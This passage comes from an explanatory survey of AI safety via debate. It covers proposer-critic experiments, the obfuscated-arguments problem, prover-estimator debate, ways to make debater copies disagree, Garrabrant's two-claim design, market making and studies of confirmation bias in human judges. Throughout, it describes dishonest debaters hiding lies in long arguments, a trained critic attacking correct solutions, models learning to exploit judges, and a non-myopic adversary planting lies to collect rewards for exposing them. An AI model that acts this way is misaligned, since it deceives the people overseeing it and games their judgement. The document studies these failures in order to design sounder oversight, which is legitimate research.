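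On the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of right solutions it rejected barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The pattern varied somewhat between judges. Opus 4.5 tended to reject too many correct solutions when it saw a solution alone, and its largest change was to accept more of them.

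### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help the judge. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, its advantage was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair. The judge also has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Among the correct decisions the researchers reviewed, the three judges that benefited worked through the problem themselves 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy, but only 16% to 31% of the time with a critic.

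Both conditions held on three pairings and neither held on the other two, so the experiment can't show that each matters on its own. Elasky and colleagues describe the first condition as a hypothesis that their five pairings support.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judge made the same decision 94% to 99% of the time on the pairings where debate helped. So at least when models haven't been trained for debate, a designer can get most of the benefit by asking for one answer and one critique. The later speeches might still matter in training, which the experiment didn't include.

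In the opening statement, the critic has to say whether the solution is right, and if it says "disagree", it has to stand by that answer. The experiment therefore supports letting a debater judge an answer without replacing it, but it doesn't show that merely raising doubts would be enough. No condition had the critic offer its own solution, so the results don't show whether a rival solution would have helped more.

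Requiring the critic to give a rival answer could be wasteful, because the debaters were better at judging solutions than at solving problems. They solved 60% to 74% of problems alone, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when judging whether a given solution was correct.

Another worry is that the judges who benefited became about as accurate as the critic, ending up within 3 points of its macro-F1. That is good only as long as the critic is trying to be accurate, and these critics had not been trained to win. If training rewarded a critic whenever the judge shared its view, the critic could win by agreeing with a wrong solution that the judge was going to accept anyway. Zero-sum training has the opposite problem, since the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to attack correct solutions.

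### An honest side that can only attack

Barnes and colleagues saw a disadvantage to only criticising in their debates between people. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that breakdown. If the dishonest debater presented this well and the honest one could only attack it, the debate seemed to go worse than when the honest debater built a case. This was an informal impression, and they report no figures for it. Evan Hubinger, who gave them feedback, was also concerned about a difference between constructive and destructive arguments, a known issue in competitive policy debate.

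These concerns are why their rules make both debaters build a case as well as attack the other's.

A debater can build a case without giving a rival answer. A debater who objects to a claim has to support the objection with claims of its own, whether or not the objection is itself an answer. In the debate about primes up to 20, "there are 8" is an answer, while "you counted 5 twice" needs support but doesn't say how many primes there are. The rules exclude a debater who has nothing to defend, but they might allow a critic who has declared a solution wrong and has to show why.

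The two sets of results may differ because only some tasks give the critic a specific error to point to. The critic can name an input on which a program fails, or an example grid that a rule doesn't fit, and the judge can check either without accepting anyone's general account of the problem. In a physics debate where the dishonest debater's claims are all true and only the approach is wrong, the honest debater has no false claim to point to, and the judge may keep thinking about the problem the dishonest debater's way until someone offers a better one.

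Elasky and colleagues' transcripts offer some support for this. On the puzzles, judges mostly erred by adopting the proposer's view of the problem, while on programming problems they mostly erred by taking shortcuts. The critic's openings on the puzzles sometimes included an alternative rule, which is close to building a case.

The judges also had different tasks. Elasky and colleagues asked whether one solution was correct, so a judge who found a flaw could reject it. Barnes and colleagues had each side defend an answer and asked the judge to pick the right one. An honest debater who spends that whole debate attacking leaves its own answer unsupported, and the judge may prefer an answer with a flawed defence to one with no defence. So the disadvantage of only criticising may come partly from the judge having to choose between two answers when only one has been defended.

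Neither group ran the same questions with and without a rival answer, which would be the obvious test. Until someone does, there is more reason to trust a lone critic when one counterexample would refute the answer than when the debaters disagree about how to approach the question.

### A flaw that nobody can find

A critic can also lose while knowing that the proposer is wrong. Barnes and colleagues end their write-up with this difficulty, now known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. Under their rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater can therefore make an argument so large that neither side can find the mistake.

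Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice says that it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that at least one claim is false, but he has to say which. When he picks a range, Alice divides it again. He almost certainly ends up at a range with no factor in it, so Alice wins.

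If Bob picks one of ten ranges at random in each of six rounds, and only one small range contains a factor, he has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Training would need around a million such debates before Alice was penalised for the lie.

Bob has the right answer here but can't use it, because the rules only let him choose where to attack. If he could defend "not prime" as his own answer, he could show the judge the quick test. That would solve the problem in this example, but on other questions his argument may be as long as Alice's, and she can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and an expert has called each one flawed without saying where.

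Random checks can still work if the argument is small enough. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study a person who challenges a single claim from a language model and offers no alternative. One of their examples is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has a 2% chance of finding the conflict. More checks improve the odds, but people make mistakes, so each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a valid schedule.

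The doubly-efficient protocols avoid the problem by requiring an argument that the debaters could write out and check in full. In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a significant sacrifice. A system that writes software would have to document every piece of its code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Probabilities instead of objections

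Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do. He no longer looks for the flaw. He says how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low.
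3. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
5. A random draw, weighted by Bob's probabilities, marks each subclaim true or false, and the protocol works out what this implies for the original claim. Alice gains if the result is on the side of Bob's earlier probability that she predicted, and loses if it is on the other side.
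6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 for it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob first said a claim was 90% likely, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. Alice gains 0.3 on average if she said his estimate was too high, and loses 0.3 if she said it was too low. The protocol multiplies these amounts by a factor that grows each round. Bob's reward for each round is the negative of Alice's.

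Suppose Alice obfuscates by offering ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a human could judge that subclaim immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she would gain nothing.

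Bob has to be able to say that exactly one subclaim is false. If he could only give ten separate probabilities of 90%, multiplying them would give a 35% chance that all ten were true, although he knows that at least one is false. The protocol therefore asks him for a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.

Bob offers no rival argument and never says why a subclaim is doubtful, so he doesn't give objections in the usual sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this lack of argument and counterargument as a limitation. But Bob does take a position on the main question at the start, when he gives the probability that the answer is yes. If he says 2%, he has nearly answered no. Alice earns her opening reward only if an answer drawn at random using that probability matches hers.

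### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs comparable computing power and keeps her from gaining much by lying. Bob's probabilities may be wrong, but Alice can't reliably tell whether they are too high or too low.

The bound on Bob's work includes the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. With two subclaims the factor is 64, and with ten it is about a billion, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few subclaims at a time. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the truth, which nobody could do for a question whose answer they don't know. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not whether ordinary training would produce him.

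An honest Alice needs protection too, since Bob could try to defeat every argument by doubting all of it. The first requirement is that she can correctly answer any subclaim that comes up. The second is that her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being changed from its true value,

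$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those in favour. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to change. So $\rho$ is 4, no matter how many studies there are.

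A proof with 20 necessary steps is much less stable. If one unknown step is wrong, each step has only a 5% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 20. Bob could cast doubt on the whole proof while being only slightly wrong about each step, and Alice would get very little reward for exposing him.

If Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses on average even when they are correct, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated arguments and rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since a dishonest Alice gains nothing from instability. But the method may then fail on questions that both debaters can answer. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces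 of uncertain evidence.

The first version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability, which affected the main theorem. The definition above comes from a July 2026 revision, which added as authors the three people who found and fixed the error. Before the correction, Beth Barnes wrote in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post announcing Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), that she was impressed by the technical achievement but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability condition gives some grounds for her caution, because the protocol doesn't accept long arguments in which every step matters, and it is easy to hide a lie in those.

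Under a related assumption, the critic may be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols with a single prover for some computations that rely on human judgement, including those whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong.

### The place of a critic in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI argues that debate needs exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input to solve outer alignment, which roughly means that training rewards the behaviour people want. It argues that with these and continued training during use, the system itself would also be sufficiently aligned in low-stakes settings, where no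 single mistake is a disaster.

Prover-estimator debate is a candidate for the second addition, at least for stable arguments. Exploration guarantees matter especially when only one debater answers, because the right answer has to come from the proposer, whereas in free-choice debate the opponent might find it first. If the proposer never tries the right answer, the critic can correctly reject every answer it gives throughout training.

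Good human input matters because the last round of prover-estimator debate treats the human's judgement as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want future protocols to deal with systematic errors in those judgements, and with debaters who hide information in how they word their subclaims.

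## The case for debating claims instead of answers

The designs described so far ask both debaters the same question. One reason to drop the shared question is that the debaters are usually copies of one model, and two copies will tend to give the same answer, which leaves the judge with nothing to decide. Anthropic describes its debaters as copies of one model, and Beth Barnes said on AXRP (2021) that designers would probably want to use copies.

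Abram Demski raised this problem in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. Several people in the thread suggested ways to make the copies disagree. Demski also passed on a more radical idea from the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant, that the debaters needn't discuss the same question.

### When both copies say Bali

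Suppose a model answers the vacation question with Bali 98% of the time and with Alaska 2% of the time. Two copies that answer independently will disagree in

$$2 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 = 3.92\%$$

of debates. In the other 96%, they name the same place, and the designer learns nothing about whether it was a good one.

This would be harmless if the copies agreed only after finding the right answer. But they are the same neural network, so they may agree from the start of training, as Demski points out. The model could settle on Bali long before any copy has argued for Hawaii.

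Vojtěch Kovařík, who co-wrote the formal model of debate, suggests letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer and take a draw. He thinks this might give better equilibria but admits that it isn't a very good training signal. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the thread, is less worried. In one of her versions, the judge assigns each answer a probability of being right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the first debater's reward is $p_1 - p_2$. Two identical answers earn 0 each. A better answer would earn more, which leaves an incentive to keep looking for one. She concedes that debaters who agree have no incentive to find flaws in the answer.

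The designer could instead have one debater answer first and give the second an incentive to answer differently. Demski had understood debate this way, with ties going to the first debater so that the second gains nothing by agreeing. But a well-trained first debater will give the best answer, leaving the second to defend a plausible lie, and a judge who has seen many such debates will come to expect this.

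Suppose the first debater is right 95% of the time, and the second raises an objection that is five times as likely to come up when the first answer is wrong as when it is right. The odds in favour of the first answer fall from 19:1 to 19:5, which is still a 79% chance of being right. A judge who judges honestly therefore sides with the first debater, and training rewards the first debater even when the objection was sound.

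Demski illustrates this with a mock debate about the sum of a long list of numbers. The first debater says 92. The second says 91, gives the sums of the two halves as 50 and 41, and challenges the first to say which is wrong. The first declines, saying that the judge trusts whoever answers first and that details would only give its opponent something to attack. It wins, and the debaters never begin to narrow down where they disagree, which is the process that makes debate useful.

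Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, replies that a debater who justifies its claims should beat one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's. That would stop the first debater from refusing, but the judge may then have to rule against an answer they still think is probably right.

### Making the copies disagree

Rohin Shah, who summarized this kind of work for the Alignment Newsletter, suggests discarding any debate in which both copies give the same answer and sampling two new answers. A person or another model can judge whether two answers are the same. The model that says Bali 98% of the time would need about 26 pairs of answers for each usable debate. At 99.9%, it would need about 500. Shah thinks that when nearly all the answers are the same, training is probably finished.

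Demski replies that if the designer moves to a new question whenever the copies agree, the skipped questions never provide a training signal, even when both copies are wrong. Drawing new answers to the same question is better but may take a great many draws.

He also doubts that the variety would last. The right answer may be too rare to come up, most other alternatives to the model's usual answer will be worse, and a model that hasn't yet learned to defend the right answer may lose debates when it gives that answer. Training could therefore teach the model to stop varying its answers before it finds a better one.

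Shah's next suggestion, importance sampling, avoids the wait. The designer has one copy say Bali and the other say Alaska, then counts the result at 3.92% of its normal weight, because the pair would have come up that often anyway. On average, the model learns what it would have learned if the designer had waited. The designer only needs to know how likely the model was to give each answer. But the low weight also means the model will be slow to switch to Alaska if that is the better answer. And the designer still needs a way to come up with Hawaii if the model hardly ever says it.

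An entropy bonus, also Shah's suggestion, rewards the model directly for varying its answers. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy of its answers is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

$H$ is 0.14 for the model that nearly always says Bali, and 1.58 for one that picks Bali, Alaska and Hawaii equally often. The designer adds a multiple of $H$ to the reward and shrinks that multiple to zero as training progresses. Early in training, this bonus rewards the model for continuing to say Hawaii even while it still loses with that answer.

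Demski agreed that some version of these techniques would probably work. But they all require someone to decide which answers count as different, which is harder than it sounds. If the designer counted "Bali", "go to Bali" and "a beach in Bali" as three answers, they would earn the same bonus as three different destinations.

### Keeping the judge neutral

Another way around the problem is to let one debater answer first without telling the judge which one did. Demski himself proposed this and thought it mostly solved the problem, but he saw two ways it could fail. First, the judge may be able to guess which answer came second, since a debater who has seen "92" and needs a believable alternative might well say "91". Second, designers may want to let debaters examine each other's internal computations to guard against deception, and the first debater could then show the judge that its opponent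 had seen its answer before choosing one.

Kosoy's version of this uses four models. Two give answers and take no further part, and the other two argue about those answers. A coin toss that only the answering models see makes one of them the proponent and the other the opponent. If the judge finally assigns probability $p$ to the proponent's answer, the proponent's reward is $p$ and the opponent's is $-p$.

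An opponent now scores worse by repeating the proponent's answer than by offering a rival that persuades the judge. If the judge would give Hawaii 90% with no rival, an opponent that also says Hawaii scores $-0.9$, while one whose rival answer brings Hawaii down to 70% scores $-0.7$. The models that argue don't know who the proponent was, so they can't reveal this to the judge. This scoring produces disagreement, but it gives up one of the attractions of free choice, because it rewards the opponent for drawing the judge away from the proponent's answer even when that answer is right.

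Kosoy had always thought of debate as a yes-or-no question with one debater on each side. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes much the same arrangement, in which copies of an AI learn to argue for yes and no or for alternative answers. The talk presents this as a way to bring out the best arguments on each side. If the designer mixes the questions well, the judge has no reason to expect one side rather than the other to be right.

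Demski liked this solution but relayed Misha Yagudin's objection that yes-or-no questions are seldom as simple as they look. The best reply is often "it depends" or "both are wrong". Whether someone should go to Bali may depend on whether they mean this month or this year, and debaters who have to say yes or no could spend the whole debate arguing about which was meant. Demski added that the most useful answers often point out a mistaken assumption in the question, which debaters can do only if they may answer freely. A model that is always given its side also gets no practice at choosing an answer.

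### Two claims and four roles

Garrabrant's proposal keeps the debate and drops the shared question. As Demski puts it, the judge could hear the debaters on two entirely different questions and decide which of them was more persuasive. The proposal borrows from the rules of Barnes and colleagues, under which each side builds a case and also attacks the other's. Demski warns that his version may be simpler than Garrabrant's and that Garrabrant had other reasons for it. In his version:

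1. The designer draws two claims, A and B, which may have nothing to do with each other.
2. One player defends A, and another criticises that defence.
3. A third player defends B, and a fourth criticises that defence.
4. A's defender and B's critic form one team, and B's defender and A's critic form the other.
5. The judge decides which team did better.

The two defenders are very unlikely to make the same case, and nobody has to check whether two answers differ. Demski thought this completely resolved his difficulty.

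It does make luck more important. Suppose A is "there are 25 primes up to 100", which is true, and B is "57 is prime", which is false. The team that defends A and criticises B is arguing for the truth both times and will probably win even if the other team argues better. The designer could cancel this advantage by having the teams swap roles and debate the same two claims again.

It's also unclear how much the second claim adds. Suppose the judge scores how well each claim stood up to criticism, as $s_A$ and $s_B$, and the first team's reward is $s_A - s_B$. The player defending A can raise $s_A$, but nothing it says about A affects $s_B$. On average, it learns the same thing it would learn from $s_A$ alone, and subtracting $s_B$ only makes its reward noisier. With this scoring, the proposal amounts to two proposer-critic debates with a joint result.

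The second claim might help if judges find it easier to compare two cases than to grade one alone. But in a preliminary experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions. Both solutions were to the same problem and no one debated them, so the result may not hold for two claims that critics have attacked.

### An answer in the first line

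A system trained in this way can defend and criticise claims, but someone who wants to know how to build a rocket ship has no claim for it to defend. Garrabrant's solution is to give it a claim that leaves the answer for the system to fill in. The person asks the system to defend the claim "I will follow the first suggestion you make in your defense of this claim." For a weather forecast, the claim would be that the system will convince the person that the first forecast it mentions is the best one.

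To defend either claim, the system has to supply a suggestion or a forecast of its own. That is an answer, because the debater chose it and puts it forward as the reply to the person's question. The first line of the argument therefore still contains an answer. The word "first" in the claim also commits the defender to that answer in advance. If the critic shows that the suggested rocket would explode, the defender can't switch to a second suggestion, because the claim was about the first.

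However, there is no longer a rival answer. As in proposer-critic debate, the critic has to show that the suggested rocket design is bad, but it doesn't need a design of its own.

The designer would also have to include claims with gaps during training, because a model that has only defended complete claims, such as "57 is prime", has not practised choosing an answer. Filling in enough gaps would give the model much the same practice as a proposer gets.

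The wording of the claim affects what the model learns. The claim about the weather is true if the system convinces the person, even if it convinces them that tomorrow will be sunny and it rains. An honest system could therefore defend it by being persuasive. "The first forecast I give in defence of this claim will turn out to be correct" would be a better claim to train on, because it is false if the system forecasts sun and it rains. The judge would still have to decide before tomorrow, but a system that persuaded the judge with a wrong forecast would at least be defending a false claim.

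### What a shared question gives the judge

Demski presents Garrabrant's proposal as more than a way to stop copies from agreeing. On this view, the usual game looks simple only because it hides how hard it is to compare answers. The judge may have to work out whether two answers are different, whether both can be right, and which is better supported when they rest on quite different considerations.

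His example is a question about large-scale irrigation. One debater might answer as an engineer and discuss water flow, while the other answers as an economist and discusses who should benefit from a state-funded system. Both could be right, and finding out whether they disagree might take a lot of work. The judge can skip this work if it only has to rank how convincing each side was. This is clearest when the claims are unrelated, since a judge could rank arguments about irrigation and prime numbers without asking whether the two claims conflict.

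Shah accepts part of this. He thinks the safety of debate comes from two equally matched players rewarded for finding flaws in each other's arguments, and Garrabrant's version has that too. But he maintains that answers are meaningfully easier to compare when they address the same question, even if the comparison is still hard.

The vacation debate shows why he may be right. When Alice says that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, she weakens the case for Bali and strengthens the case for Alaska, and the judge can compare the trips by the same standards of warmth, cost and convenience. If Bob were defending a claim about prime numbers, the judge would have to decide whether a fairly good case for Alaska is better than a fairly good case about primes. The judge would probably end up asking how well each debater did for someone in its position, which rewards skill in arguing more than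 having a good answer.

Some experimental evidence supports Shah's side. Arnesen and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate over ordinary consultancy came from showing the judge a case for each answer, even when neither side had read the other's case. Under Garrabrant's rules, the judge would see a case for one answer and criticism of it, which may or may not work as well. Garrabrant's proposal is more attractive for questions like the one about irrigation, where the two answers have so little in common that arguing for one does little to refute the other.

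Kosoy also worries that a judge who sees good answers most of the time may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments. She doesn't think that asking different questions solves this. Whether it does seems to depend on where the claims come from. If the designer draws as many false claims as true ones, the judge has to stay alert. But if the claim has a gap for the defender to fill, the judge has less and less reason to listen to the critic as the defender gets better at filling it.

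### An adversary with no side

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) separates answers from arguments in a different way, with one model that only gives the answer and another that only argues. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes market making as a variant of debate.

The first model, the predictor, estimates how likely a person is to say yes to a question after reading all the arguments. The second model, the adversary, then writes an argument meant to change that estimate as much as possible. They repeat this until the estimate stops changing or they reach the step limit. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p^*$. After training, people keep only the predictor.

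If the predictor's estimate before a given argument is $p_t$ and its estimate afterwards is $p_{t+1}$, the adversary's reward for that step is

$$|p_{t+1} - p_t|,$$

and the predictor tries to minimise

$$-p^* \log p_t - (1 - p^*) \log (1 - p_t),$$

which is smallest when $p_t = p^*$. Suppose that the question is whether to go to Bali.

| The adversary's argument | Predictor's estimate afterwards | Adversary's reward |
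|---|---|---|
| None yet | 70% | |
| The passport won't arrive in time | 20% | 0.50 |
| Expedited service takes two weeks | 65% | 0.45 |
| Bali has a lot of beaches | 65% | 0 |

If the person's final probability is 65%, the predictor's loss is 0.65 for its first estimate and 1.12 for its estimate of 20%. The predictor should have accounted for someone bringing up the expedited service. With enough training, it should estimate 65% from the start and keep that estimate whatever the adversary says.

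The adversary has argued against Bali and then for it. In an ordinary debate, a player that changed sides would lose, and this commitment to one answer makes a lie hard to defend. The adversary here has no answer to commit to, so Hubinger relies on the adversary's next move to discourage lying. If it falsely claims that Bali's airport has closed and the estimate falls from 65% to 5%, it can earn 0.6 in the next step by exposing the lie. Once the predictor learns that the adversary exposes its own lies, it will stop reacting to them, and lying will earn nothing. Hubinger would also let the adversary cross-examine a saved copy of itself from the previous step.

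This works only if the adversary optimizes only for its current step. An adversary that planned ahead could release information a little at a time, which is the problem Hubinger mentions, or tell a lie to collect the reward for exposing it later. He calls the required property myopia and thinks it would be easier to check for in market making than in debate, because an overseer would only need to detect whether the model plans ahead at all, whereas a debater has to plan within a debate but not beyond it.

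For open questions, the predictor gives a probability to every reply the person might write. Hubinger argues that it should then take account of every potentially convincing position, while a debate covers only the two that the debaters chose. The same-answer problem does not arise, because only one model answers.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models. It describes traders that buy and sell claims according to their beliefs, so that the price approaches the group's shared opinion. This differs from Hubinger's quantity, which is what a person would think after hearing the arguments.

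### What the person would think and what is true

The comments on *AI safety via market making* contain a long argument about whether the predictor would end up telling the truth. One commenter says the judge has to do more in market making than in a debate, because they have to reach the right conclusion themselves from the arguments they've read, instead of only seeing which of two arguments is better.

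Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers and the person can only check sums of two numbers. Debaters can keep halving the list until they reach a single number, which takes ten steps. In market making, the person needs about a thousand checked additions, because they have no reason to trust the adversary's total for half the list. In complexity theory terms, the commenter puts debate at PSPACE and market making at NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

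Hubinger replies that the adversary could quote the predictor. If the predictor gives 50 as the sum of one half of the list and 41 as the sum of the other, the person only has to add 50 and 41. If the predictor is right about single numbers, it will learn to be right about pairs, then about lists of four, and so on. The commenter objects that the person would be trusting the predictor about sums they can't check. The predictor might support "2 + 5 = 8" with "8 − 5 = 2", and support that with "2 + 5 = 8". We can tell which addition problems are simpler and start from those, but it's much less clear what the simpler questions are for a question about irrigation policy.

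Another example from the comments concerns coins. Imagine 100 tossed coins, 60 of which are heads. Both models can see all of them, but the person sees only the ten that the adversary reveals, and assumes that half of the rest are heads. If the adversary reveals ten coins at random, about six will be heads, so the person will on average guess

$$6 + \frac{90}{2} = 51.$$

The predictor can determine that the answer is 60, but its loss is lowest if it outputs 51. Likewise, in feature debate, the best answer was the one the judge would reach rather than the true one.

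If the adversary had time to reveal every coin and did so, the predictor could say 60. The commenter points out that the adversary would then earn nothing, because no coin would change the estimate, and that it could earn more by revealing coins unpredictably. Hubinger answers that this reasoning requires the adversary to consider how its habits affect the predictor, which a properly myopic adversary wouldn't do. The commenter asks how to train such an adversary, and Hubinger says that ordinary training wouldn't push against myopia but that guaranteeing it would need additional constraints.

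A prediction can also be stable because an early message from the adversary persuaded the person to stop reading. Nothing the adversary says later will then change the person's mind, and the predictor will learn this. Market making doesn't require the arguing model to have an answer, but it still depends on the person reaching the right conclusion, perhaps more than debate does.

### Hearing the answer before the reasons

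Another reason to leave answers out is that a judge who has already heard an answer may read the reasons with it in mind, noticing what supports it and overlooking what doesn't. Most debates carry this risk because the judge hears the answers first. The basic version of market making avoids this because the person sees the adversary's arguments but not the prediction.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge answers from an AI system they know is usually right, in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a guess and a probability, talked to an older OpenAI model, and then gave a final answer. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read an AI-written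 argument for each answer before the conversation.

People gave the model's answer a probability of 53% on average before the conversation and 81% afterwards. They were right 71% of the time in the end, but would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. Recchia and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model's answer, in log-odds. The average movement was 1.60 without the arguments and 1.07 with them, so someone who started at 50% would end at 83% without them and 74% with them. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though this came from an exploratory analysis. Their probabilities were less well calibrated overall, which is what we'd expect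 if they put too little trust in a model that was usually right.

The 106 freelancers in the second study had much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, gave another probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

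The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Doing research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any evidence for one of GPT-4's claims as evidence for its conclusion. In their Lojban example, someone might confirm that GPT-4 had translated one word correctly and become surer that the whole translation was right.

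A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer or its reasons, and they were also right 73% of the time. This suggests that seeing an answer that is right three-quarters of the time added very little to what people could find out for themselves, but it is weak evidence because the group was small and individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

These results show that people are too easily convinced by an answer and its reasons together. Neither study had a group that read the reasons without the answer, so the results don't show that the answer was the cause. GPT-4's reasons may have been persuasive on their own.

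They also apply more directly to designs with one proposer, where the judge knows which answer the AI favours, as the participants did, than to debates between two stated answers. In those debates, the judge hears both answers before either side argues, and neither is obviously the one the system believes. The two arguments in the first study were a bit like a debate with one turn each, and people who read them deferred less. Stating two answers may therefore protect against this bias better than stating none.

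Leaving out the answer may not prevent the bias. Recchia and colleagues warn that a judge who can guess what the system would say may be influenced by the guess. For example, someone who asks an AI system whether it is trustworthy can easily guess that it will say yes.

Juries also have to choose whether to vote first and then argue about the vote, or go through the evidence before anyone states a verdict. An early vote could make jurors reluctant to abandon what they've said, and it could tell the others what to expect. Only the second effect is a worry for debate, where the rules deliberately hold debaters to what they've said and the judge hasn't taken a side. Even if juries do better by discussing the evidence first, we'd need to know which effect was responsible before applying the result to AI debate. Unlike the judge in a debate, the participants in both of Recchia and colleagues'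 studies took a side before they saw the AI's reasoning, and many still moved towards the AI.

As a compromise, debaters could commit to answers that the judge doesn't see until the end. The opponent would know which answer to attack, and the judge would read the reasons first. Recchia and colleagues mention a review by Bertrand and colleagues of research on AI-assisted decisions. The review lists delaying the system's prediction among the proposed remedies for confirmation bias, along with giving arguments for alternatives and stating the system's uncertainty.

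In the rebuilt digit game, which tested a similar idea, hiding the named digits from the judge didn't make the first debater more accurate under any of the three rules. But that judge was a small network, and there is no reason to think a confident answer would sway it.

The compromise would also be hard to carry out in ordinary language. If Alice said that the passport won't arrive in time, the judge would know that she isn't defending Bali. On a yes-or-no question, a debater's first objection would usually reveal their answer.
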